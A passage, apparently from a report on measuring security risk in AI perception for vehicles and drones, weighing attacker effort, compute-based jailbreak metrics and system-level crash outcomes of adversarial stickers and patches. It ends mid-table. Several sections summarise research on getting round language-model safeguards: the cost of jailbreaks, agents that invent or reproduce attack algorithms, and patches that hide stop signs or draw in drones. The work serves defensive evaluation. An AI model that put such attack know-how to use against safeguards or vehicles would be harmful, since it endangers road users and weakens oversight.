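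Verendel's survey neither showed nor claimed that quantification is impossible. Shostack (2010), in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that the hypothesis was too broad. He argued that health, like security, cannot be represented correctly in one number, yet doctors measure many aspects of it, and that a number can be useful without being correct. A commenter who had heard Verendel present the paper was more pessimistic, predicting that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

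That prediction was partly wrong. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, reviewed studies of real incidents and found that indicators of security do help to explain which organisations get compromised, but only after allowing for how exposed each organisation is and how many attackers it faces. Without that correction, some data seem to show that organisations that spend more on security suffer more compromises. This is probably because attractive targets both spend more and are attacked more often.

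There is now some evidence that security measurements track outcomes in ordinary computer networks. This evidence doesn't validate any particular loss figure or cover attacks on a car's perception system, for which nobody has comparable records. Even for ransomware, Huang and Cornell (2026) find models hard to validate because comprehensive data are still missing.

### The case for stating the guess

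Defenders of expected loss can reply that every method relies on a guess about how likely an attack is, and that stating the guess as a number at least lets others correct it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) shows how this can work, although it covers criminals' use of AI rather than attacks on AI. It breaks attacks into steps and gives separate estimates for the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. The estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer individually and then revise their answers after seeing the group's, and from language models that simulate experts. A reader who doubts one estimate can replace it and run the simulation again.

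Experience can also show that a numerical estimate is wrong. If an assessor expects one sticker attack a year on a fleet, and attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing none in three years is only about 5%. Three years without an observed attack are therefore good evidence that the estimate was too high, provided that someone would have noticed an attack. An assessor who had given the original estimate the same weight as one year of observation would now lower it to 0.25 attacks a year. A feasibility rating of "medium" doesn't imply a rate, so neither three years without attacks nor three years with many could contradict it.

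This reply works best for frequent attacks and worst for catastrophes. If the €200 million attack on fleet B has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without it is 99%. If the yearly chance is one in 100, the chance of ten years without it is still 90%. Observing ten years without the attack therefore barely helps to distinguish the two probabilities, although the expected loss is ten times higher in the second case.

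## Whether attacker effort fits on one scale

In the expected-loss formula, effort matters only through the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. To estimate that chance for attackers with different resources, an assessor needs a measure of their effort. Schröder and Breier concluded that no single number could provide one. The idea that a single number is enough is older and comes from reliability engineering, which uses time as the measure for unintended failures.

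### Effort in place of time

Engineers measure a component's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by how much effort an attacker spends before a breach. They argued that time is rarely a good measure for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Some attacks also take almost no time. For example, a bribe can be offered quickly, and its chance of working depends on its size.

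Let *E* be the effort spent up to the next breach. It varies from one attack to another, so it has a probability distribution. The security function is the chance that the system withstands an effort of *e*:

*R(e) = P(E > e)*

The hazard rate is

*h(e) = f(e) / R(e)*,

where *f* is the probability density of *E*. It gives the chance of a breach in the next small unit of effort, if there has been none so far.

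Suppose 100 people of similar ability each try to design a sticker that defeats a sign recogniser, and 51 of them succeed within 30 hours:

| Hours of work | Successes in this period | R(e) at the end | Hazard per ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 10 to 20 | 14 of 70 | 0.56 | 20% |
| 20 to 30 | 7 of 56 | 0.49 | 12.5% |

The hazard falls here, which Littlewood and colleagues thought likely if attackers try their best ideas first. It would rise if attackers learned from their failures. If the two effects cancelled out, the hazard would be constant and *R(e)* would be exponential, as in the simplest reliability models. A hundred people working for an hour each would then be as dangerous as one person working for a hundred hours, but Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. They also thought *R(e)* might level off above zero, because some systems may resist any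 amount of effort.

VentureBeat reports such a curve for automated attacks on the language model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A constant hazard of 4.7% per attempt would have given 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, the hazard averaged only about 0.65% per attempt. The attackers may have used up their best ideas, or the easy targets may have fallen early and left only the hard ones, but the three percentages aren't enough to tell which.

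Littlewood and colleagues wanted to judge a system by *R(e)* and to consider separately how often attackers spend that effort. They compared this to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which engineers can rate by the chance that it fails when needed. Frequent emergencies don't make it a worse protection system. In the sticker example, someone who gives up after ten hours has a 30% chance of success. If ten such people try each year, three will succeed on average. If one tries every ten years, the average is 0.03 a year. The recogniser is equally secure in both cases, because only the frequency of attacks differs.

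This separation is useful for a manufacturer, who can test the recogniser but can't count future attackers. But it requires a unit for *e*. Littlewood and colleagues described effort as an indirect measure of money, elapsed time, experience, ability and more. They assumed a suitable variable existed and didn't construct one.

### What the intrusion experiments recorded

Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues wanted data on attacker effort, and their paper *On measurement of operational security* (1994) describes a pilot experiment to find out whether anyone could collect it. *Security intrusion process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) then reported on an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did.

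Jonsson and Olovsson divided the attacks into three phases. In the learning phase, students rarely succeeded, and then mostly by luck. In the standard phase, they succeeded much more often. In the innovative phase, when they had to invent something new, their success rate dropped again. During the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, so the ordinary formulas of reliability theory might apply there.

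*A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), a doctoral thesis from the same university, says that a full measure of effort would have to include the attacker's education, skill and experience, the resources used, processor time, time online and hours of work. The exponential result is about time alone. Time could stand in for effort because the attackers were all students facing the same system, so the other factors probably varied little. The experiments therefore support a single scale for similar attackers doing familiar things, but they give no way to compare a student's week of work with a day's work in a state-funded laboratory.

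### Perturbation size

Research on image classifiers usually limits how much an attack may change a picture. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, uses ten models that still classify 43% to 71% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

This limit gives some indication of how conspicuous the attack is, but little indication of how much work it takes. Raising the limit from 8 steps to 16 usually lets the attacker find a successful change with less computation.

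Nor is size a single scale. Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels. One attack changes all 1,024 pixels by 8 steps, and another, more like a sticker, changes 40 pixels by 200 steps:

| Way of measuring size | All pixels by 8 | 40 pixels by 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 8 | 200 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 256 | 1,265 |
| Sum of all changes | 8,192 | 8,000 |

The sticker is 25 times as large by the first measure and slightly smaller by the last. *Auto-ART* uses all three measures, because a test that uses only one can miss failures that another would reveal. A model's score for changes of up to 8 steps is weak evidence of how well it resists stickers, which exceed that limit on nearly every pixel they cover.

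### Queries and money

The number of queries is easy to record, and the success rate can depend heavily on it. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which language models attack other language models, the attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases on their first turn and in 8.3 to 19.0% when they had 15 rounds. Three different attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The three also had more attempts in total, so the differences among them may explain only part of the gain.

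Counting queries treats them all as equal. A query to an online service may cost less than a cent, while a query to a car may mean printing a new sticker for a road sign and driving past it again. The count also leaves out any work the attacker does between queries.

Other researchers calculate the cost of a success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget per target by the success rate:

*ĉ = b̄ / ASR*

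If an attacker spends 20 queries per target and succeeds on 40% of targets, the attacker needs an average of 50 queries per success. The same formula works for seconds or euros, and dividing the effort per success with a defence by the effort without it gives a unitless ratio. But the average doesn't show how much effort a particular target takes. An attacker who wants to defeat the recogniser in one model of car may find that it is among the 60% of targets on which the attack fails.

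Money has the advantage that it can cover several kinds of expense. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to pay to find a reusable way around the safeguards of four leading language models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models gave way for less than $300, one of them for $24 in its weakest area. The tests found no such method below an estimated $14,000 for the other two. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains the estimate as approximately

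*cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate*.

With invented figures of $0.05 per attempt, 40 candidates and 20 attempts per candidate, the cost would be $40. The cost depends on how efficiently the attacker tests candidates, so the paper gives separate estimates for an attacker who first screens each candidate on a few samples, such as eight, and for one who runs the full test on every candidate.

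The price per attempt comes from the fee for using the model. The formula doesn't include wages, so it leaves out the hours someone spends thinking up candidates. The figure would also fall by half if the provider halved its fees, even though the safeguards would be no weaker. Both points would matter for a car, where labour and travel are probably most of the cost.

### Risk-compute curves

Measuring attacker effort in computation avoids the problem of changing prices. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on language models by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with *N* parameters uses about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (words or parts of words). The count includes operations by the target, any model that helps the attacker, and a judge model that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

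Each attack could take up to ten steps on every harmful request in a test set. For each limit *λ* on the number of steps, *R̂(λ)* is the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded, and *C̄(λ)* is the average computation spent per request. Plotting *R̂(λ)* against *C̄(λ)* gives a risk-compute curve. This curve is close to *1 − R(e)* in the notation of Littlewood and colleagues, with computation as the effort *e*.

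Two numbers summarise the curve. The compute to 50% risk is the smallest average computation at which at least half of the requests succeed:

*C₅₀ = min { C̄(λ) : R̂(λ) ≥ 0.5 }*

*C₅₀* is infinite if the attack never reaches 50% risk. The other summary starts from the area under the curve, *∫ R̂ dC̄*. Suppose the risk is 20% at 10 TFLOPs (trillion operations), 50% at 20 and 60% at 40. Then *C₅₀* is 20 TFLOPs, and the area from 10 to 40 is 3.5 + 11 = 14.5. Dividing the area by the largest computation, 40, gives 0.36, roughly the average risk over the range. An attack that succeeds early scores higher than one that reaches the same final risk late. Ehghaghi and colleagues define "average efficiency" this way but report it in risk per TFLOP, so they presumably divided by computation twice.

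The table shows *C₅₀* in TFLOPs for three kinds of attack. Gradient search uses the model's internals to adjust the input step by step. Rewriting uses a second model to rephrase the request, and templates wrap the request in ready-made text.

| Target model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
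| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On the 7-billion model, gradient search needs about 18 times as much computation as templates to reach the same risk. The success rates after ten steps, 73% and 94%, are much closer together. The last two rows show that the ranking of models depends on the attack, even when effort is measured in a common unit. Extra safety training increased the computation needed to attack the model with templates or rewriting but reduced it for gradient search. The computation needed also differed about fivefold between kinds of harmful request on the same model.

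Some of these differences come from how compute is counted. Each step of gradient search runs the target many times, so attacking a larger model takes more compute even if the number of steps stays the same. For templates, counting the judge's compute distorts the figures. Ten replies from the smallest model take about 3 TFLOPs at most, so the judge must account for more than half of the 8.2 TFLOPs counted for that model, and an attacker who can see the result doesn't need a judge. By the published formula, a single judgement would take about 30 TFLOPs, which is more than the 8.2 TFLOP total, so the absolute values for attacks that take little compute are doubtful.

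### What carries over to perception models

The method should work for a sign recogniser, since a tester can count an image model's operations in much the same way. Computation may even be a more natural measure for image models than for most of computer security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people usually find the best attacks on computer systems through ingenuity, whereas simple algorithms that need little computation break image classifier defences far better than any human could.

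Computing an attack is so cheap that the expense is unlikely to hold anyone back. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card to run gradient search on 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. At a rental price of €2 an hour, that is at most ten cents per request. A search for a physical sticker takes longer because the sticker has to work from many angles, but travel, printing and testing would probably still cost more. A risk-compute curve could show which of two search methods is more efficient, but it couldn't compare a sticker with a laser, whose main requirements are equipment and access.

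Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a small model and tried them on a larger one, as an attacker who can't see inside the target might. The success rate rose quickly to about 15% and then levelled off, even with more computation. Littlewood and colleagues had suspected this kind of limit above zero. An attacker working on a substitute for a car's recogniser could meet a similar limit, although its height would depend on how similar the two models are.

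### Machine time and human skill

Elapsed time measures how long the attacker has to wait. Ehghaghi and colleagues chose to count operations instead, because hardware and software settings can change running times by orders of magnitude.

In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) compares the computing time that attackers and defenders need. His experiments show that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so doubling the job only doubles the time, and he concludes that attackers have a computational advantage. If, for example, a manufacturer needed 40 hours to retrain a recogniser and an attacker needed two seconds to find an image that defeats it, the defender would spend 72,000 times as much computing time per round. Meyers also developed a measure that predicts failure from survival time, which is how long a model withstands attack,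 so that weak designs can be rejected early. He later extended it to cost and found that cheap, low-precision hardware could improve robustness without reducing accuracy. His method is close to what Littlewood and colleagues had in mind, with computing time as the unit of effort.

The time a computer spends on an attack differs from the time the attacker spends, though. A search may run overnight unattended, and an hour on site near a busy junction may be harder to arrange than a week of computing.

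Skill is the hardest part of attacker effort to fit on one scale because an attacker doesn't use it up. An expert may achieve in ten hours what a layman couldn't in a thousand. The smart-card industry deals with this by sorting attackers into skill levels. In the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a proficient attacker can follow procedures that others have written. An expert can also implement a newly published attack from a paper, devise a new one, or operate equipment that can't be learned from a manual alone.

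### Finding an attack and repeating it

Unlike the automotive standard, the European rules for smart cards divide an attack into identification and exploitation. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) defines identification as inventing the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation as repeating it on another card using a script. Evaluators rate each phase separately because users of the certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes once someone has put the script on the internet.

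A patch that someone designs once and prints many times fits this scheme well. The points below are those of the smart-card rules for time and expertise only, and the levels are illustrative:

| Phase | Time | Expertise | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the patch | under a month (3) | expert (5) | 8 |
| Printing and placing a copy | under a day (3) | layman (0) | 3 |

The rules add the two phases, which gives 11 points. They also let the certification body decide when an attack technique has become mature. After that, the time and expertise needed to develop the technique no longer add points. If the patch depended only on such a technique, the total would drop to 3, even though the product had not changed.

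Suppose the design costs €20,000 and each copy costs €15 to print and place. The first copy then costs €20,015. If the designer makes 1,000 copies, the average cost is €35 per copy. Someone who downloads the finished design pays only €15 per copy. All three figures are correct, so anyone who reports only one should say whose effort it measures. For a manufacturer with a large fleet, the design cost affects how soon the first attack comes, and the cost per copy affects how far the attack spreads afterwards.

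ENISA warns that full sharing among attackers is a worst-case assumption, because rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. An adversarial patch may also stop working when the manufacturer updates the recogniser. If the attacker then has to search for a new one, they must repeat much of the design work.

### Why effort ratings age

A newly published attack can immediately make a rating out of date. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou recommend reassessing a rating whenever someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

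Better attack algorithms also shift the risk-compute curves, even when the target and budget stay the same. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms for language models and asked them to develop better ones under a fixed limit on computation. Against one safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of the test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Against a model hardened by adversarial training, the figures were 100% and 82%. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing ideas, and agents that started without the library did much worse. A risk-compute curve measured with older algorithms can therefore make a model look harder to attack than it is.

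Agents also affect ratings for expertise. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns papers about attacks on language models into working code. The strongest of these reproductions succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models. The smart-card rules define an expert partly by the ability to implement a newly published attack. If software can do this, that step no longer requires an expert, although other steps still may.

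*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for perception models. It contains 75 defences for image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 from a training course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to alter the images within a fixed limit. It breaks a defence if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half. In the first version, the best agent broke 21% of the research defences. In the final version, published a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 30% for the best single model they name and 37% for several agents together. Together, the agents broke 87% of the course defences.

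The strongest agent in the first version failed to get 20 of the 51 research defences running in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that relied on an outdated software library. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in messy code, which adds to the effort of an attack without making the classifier more robust. Carlini and colleagues noted that agents had recently improved from 4% to 55% on a standard test of software repair in under a year, so this obstacle has probably shrunk a good deal since, and the 2025 figures are best read as a lower limit.

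Model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence attempted. The most expensive model completed working attacks on only three of the research defences, while the cheapest completed six. The cheapest broke 13% of the research defences by the benchmark's criterion, so each success cost about $4 on average, not counting the graphics card. A run took 24 to 56 hours, apparently for the whole collection.

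If an agent could do the same for the sticker rated earlier under the automotive standard, the time might fall from a month to a week and the expertise from expert to proficient. The total would drop from 14 points to 8, feasibility would rise from medium to high, and the risk value would rise from 4 to 5. This is a projection, since the benchmark covers only digital changes to images. Someone would still have to print the sticker, place it and test it on the road, so the points for access and equipment would stay the same.

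### When one scale is defensible

Cryptographers have long expressed the strength of a cipher as the computation needed to break it. They assume the attacker knows the design and has the skill, so computation is the only scarce resource. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, found that researchers had been very successful at measuring building blocks such as ciphers, but much less so at measuring whole systems. Even for passwords, where the number of guesses is an obvious unit, the count depends on the guessing method, and Pendleton and colleagues advise caution with figures based on only one method.

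The same condition can hold for parts of a machine-learning attack. If two recognisers face the same black-box attack and the attacker lacks only unlimited access to the output, the number of queries is a sound measure of effort. If two search methods target the same model with the same kind of sticker, the amount of computation is an adequate measure. In each case the attack is fixed and only one resource limits the attacker, so a tester can report *R(e)* directly, without points or weights.

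When attacks use several scarce resources, money is the best candidate for a common unit, but the conversion depends on the attacker. Suppose one attack takes 200 hours of work and €100 of materials, and another takes 5 hours and €5,000. The first costs €2,100 and the second €5,050 for a student who values an hour at €10, but for a consultant who values an hour at €100 they cost €20,100 and €5,500. The second attack becomes cheaper above about €25 an hour. An assessor can report either total as a single number, provided that they name the attacker and the date and publish the hours and materials with it.

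Agents make this conversion easier for some work that used to require an expert, because that work can now be priced. Schröder and Breier's objection is therefore weaker for digital attacks than it was in 2024, but it remains strong where no market price exists. For example, an attacker who needs to alter a manufacturer's training data can't gain access by renting more graphics cards. A bribe might work, but no assessor has a reliable figure for how large it would have to be.

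## Whether errors in the model become harm in the system

A risk estimate combines the effort an attack takes with the damage it does. Schröder and Breier measured damage as a sign classifier's loss of accuracy, while an impact rating under the automotive standard is based on the crash. The two measures would rank attacks the same way if a fixed share of misread signs led to accidents, but tests on simulated and real vehicles have found no such fixed share. Some attacks fool a model most of the time without changing the vehicle's behaviour, while some small errors lead to a collision.

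### What testers count at each level

| Level | Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Accuracy loss | The drop in the share of images with the right label |
| Component | Precision and recall | False detections and missed ones |
| Component | Attack success rate | The share of frames in which the attack works |
| System | Collision rate | The share of runs that end in a collision |
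| System | Stopping failure | The share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line |
| System | Lateral displacement | The distance from the lane centre, in metres |
| System | Time outside the lane | The seconds the car spends across a lane marking |
| System | Time to collision | The seconds until impact if nobody brakes or swerves |

A system-level test usually runs in a closed loop, in which the vehicle reacts to the model's output and its reaction changes what the camera captures next. In an open-loop test, the model's output does not affect the recorded drive.

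### Between the recogniser and the brakes

A tracker links detections from many frames into one object. It typically starts a track after a few consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, deletes an object after 5 misses, the one in Baidu's Apollo after 6, and a research tracker after 40. At 20 frames a second, an attack would have to hide a sign continuously for 0.25 to 2 seconds, depending on the tracker.

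Many vehicles also fuse the camera's output with laser or radar measurements or with a map. If the map contains the stop sign, the car may stop even though the camera misses it. The planner then determines which objects matter to the car's path, so missing a pedestrian on the far pavement may not affect how the car drives. But Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that fusion and trajectory planning can also amplify errors.

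Braking distance determines which frames count. A car at speed *v* that slows down at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d = v² / (2a)*

to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), that is about 20 metres with hard braking of 6 m/s² and 36 metres with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s². Hiding the sign only after the car has passed this point achieves nothing, because a car that knew about the sign is already braking. A human driver may also step in, but one who takes two seconds to react at this speed travels 31 metres before touching the brake.

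### Stop signs in simulated traffic

In 2022 Shen, Wang and colleagues published *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks on driving AI and defences against them. Only 25.4% of the work included any system-level evaluation, and only 7.4% did for camera-based object detection, the most popular target. In research on drones, by contrast, every attack had a system-level evaluation, perhaps because many of the attacks targeted radio links rather than perception models. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) criticises drone vision research for the same gap, because that research concentrates on detection and doesn't model how visual errors affect flight.

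Shen and colleagues also used a simulated car with a tracker to test three published attacks that hide stop signs. They ran all 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. One attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car run the sign only at 10 mph, and the other two attacks never made it do so. The attacks worked best at close range, when the tracker had already registered the sign. To check the simulator, they compared its detection results with those from 20 physical drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports the realism of the simulated images but doesn't validate the simulated braking.

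Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in a 2023 study. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from a roadside position at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often each object detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then fed these detection rates into the driving simulator SVL. The rest of the simulated vehicle consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a controller from OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. The car drove ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

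None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation, although the most effective had a component-level success rate of 71.2%. One attack left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to brake.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Misses at those distances still counted as successes for the attack. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added only about five points.

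Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. They focused on the distances at which failing to detect the sign can still prevent the car from stopping, and on the sizes at which the sign appears as the car approaches. The table leaves out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Component success, before → after | Violations before | Violations after |
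|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

Component-level success rose by about 18 points on average, while the violation rate rose by about 72 points. (The 10% needed a further adjustment to the attack.) Within the critical distances, though, component-level success more than doubled, from about 31% to 69%. A component-level figure can therefore be informative if the tester measures it at the distances where the vehicle makes its decision.

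The same attack can also give different results in different cars. At 35 mph with gentle braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it caused none with either tracker's settings. A car that brakes gently has to start braking 36 metres from the sign, where the attack hid the sign in every frame. A car that brakes hard can wait until 20 metres, and between 20 and 25 metres the attack hid the sign in only 12% of frames.

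Attacks can also do harm without a redesign. A published attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs in its original form and in 82% after the redesign.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 70% of frames. The tracker deletes the sign after six misses in a row and restores it at the next detection. The car fails to stop if the sign is absent from the tracker when braking has to begin, so the attack has to succeed in all of the last six frames before that point. If each frame is independent of the others,

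*P(missed stop) = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12*.

A success rate of 90% per frame would give 53%. With the tracker that needs 40 misses, even 98% per frame gives only 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same sign from the same angle in the same light. A miss therefore makes another miss more likely. Suppose that 90% of misses lead to another miss in the next frame, while the overall share stays at 70%. The chance of six in a row is then 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 41%. Here are some other ways in which the same 70% could come about:

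| How the misses fall | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 12% |
| 90% of misses lead to another miss | 41% |
| The attack works in every frame of an approach or in none | 70% |
| The detector always finds the sign just before the braking point | 0% |
| The detector finds the sign only after the braking point | 100% |

The 70% alone does not narrow down the chance of a missed stop, which also depends on the tracker's rule for restoring a sign. If the tracker requires several detections in a row to restore one, an earlier run of misses may be enough to cause a missed stop. The chance of six misses in a row somewhere in 20 independent frames is 54%, so the chance of a missed stop could be as high as 54% instead of 12%.

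The 2023 simulation assumes that missed detections are independent of one another. Wang and colleagues removed detections at random, at the rate they had measured for each distance range. Real misses probably come in clusters, so some of the 0% results may be too low.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

The simulated cars used publicly available detectors, but the same group at the University of California, Irvine, also tested commercially sold cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which it presented at a security conference in early 2025. The group prepared three published sign-hiding attacks on each of two academic models, then tried them on the stop-sign and speed-limit displays of four recent cars. Because not every car recognises both signs, there were 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, each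 with three trials.

Two combinations, both involving the stop-sign display of the same car, worked in all three trials, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred the attacks from one academic model to another. The academic transfer rates also didn't predict which attack would work on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes.

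These tests measured the sign shown on the dashboard, not braking, so they cover more of the system than a component-level test but do not measure harm. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the group tested only one model from each of four.

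They suggest that memory explains much of the gap. In one test, they showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign as if it were there. Such a system needs to detect a sign only once, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every opportunity, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If the attack succeeds with probability *x* at each of *m* independent opportunities, the chances of success for the whole approach are

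*hiding = xᵐ* and *appearing = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ*.

With *x* = 0.5 and five opportunities, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%, although a component-level test would give both 50%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measured rates, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. In transfer tests of two attacks from the same earlier paper, the success rate came to 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack.

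However, memory can't fully explain the commercial results, because the one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign display, and the two successful attacks were against a car that has it. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, which gives a car five times as many opportunities to detect a sign as it would have at 25 mph. Hiding a sign from a car with memory may therefore be easier on an ordinary street than in these tests. The researchers also didn't test their group's 2023 redesign, because nobody had shown that it transfers to unknown models.

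### Errors that the rest of the vehicle absorbs

End-to-end driving systems, which replace most of the usual chain with one model, have fewer stages that might correct an error. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three such systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane initially failed on every system, even when they produced the model output the attacker wanted.

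In two of the systems, the model predicts points along the road ahead, and a separate controller turns them into steering. The patches bent the predicted path, but the steering stayed close to normal. Both systems discard the predicted path and steer towards the next GPS target if the path heads too far away from that target. When the researchers switched off this rule in one system, the car left its lane. In the other, the attack failed even without the rule, probably because of how its controller computes the steering.

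The attacker in these tests knew the image model completely but designed the patches without considering the controller or the GPS rule. The 2023 redesign shows how much an attacker can gain by considering the rest of the vehicle, so the failures are evidence about these patches more than about steering attacks in general. Still, Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in their simulated town. That limit holds as long as the attacker can't also falsify the GPS signal.

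A model's explanation is an even less reliable guide to what the car will do. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce written reasoning along with a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the models' text instructions, for example by changing capital letters or scrambling words. In closed-loop simulation, up to 62% of attacks changed the meaning of the reasoning, up to 72% pushed the car off its normal course, and collisions became more frequent. But the two changes were only weakly correlated. The reasoning often changed when the path did not, and sometimes the path changed substantially with little change in the reasoning.

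Teymoorianfard and colleagues also subtracted the car's error in the same scene without an attack, so that ordinary drift wouldn't count as success. *Off the Rails* (2026), which tests patches against driving planners on recorded drives, shows why a control is useful. A patch with a random texture scored a 100% success rate on one planner, even though it didn't make collisions more frequent. Patches designed as attacks raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner. Because the drives were recordings, other traffic couldn't react, so these figures don't measure how many collisions would have followed.

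### Small errors that a controller turns into harm

Controllers can also make an error worse. A drone that follows a person usually draws a box around the person in the camera image and keeps that box at a constant size. If the box shrinks, the controller moves the drone closer, as it would if the person were moving away. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with a patterned umbrella that makes the box too small.

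A person's size in the image is inversely proportional to distance. If the model makes the box 20% too narrow and 20% too short, a drone that should stay 10 metres away settles at 8 metres. Yet the smaller box covers 64% of the correct one, and under a common standard, a box counts as correct if the overlap is at least 50%. A component-level test could therefore record no error while the drone is two metres too close. If the error persists or grows as the drone approaches, the drone may come within reach of a net or hit the umbrella.

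The researchers ran physical tests on drones they had built, with full knowledge of the tracking model. In every test, the attack pulled the drone close enough for capture, a sensor attack or a crash. The attack also worked on three commercial drones whose software the researchers couldn't inspect, and some of these demonstrations ended in capture or a crash.

In driving, a brief error can cause harm if it comes at the wrong time. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines cars that share sensor data. The attacker sends false data that make a stopped vehicle appear slightly outside the victim car's lane. This delayed the victim's braking in 4 of 10 closed-loop runs, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when the time to collision was 0.1 seconds.

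An attack doesn't have to affect every frame. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) blurred the camera images of two end-to-end driving systems in CARLA to imitate an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. The simulator scores each drive as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

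| Frames with blur | Transfuser, driving score | Interfuser, driving score |
|---|---|---|
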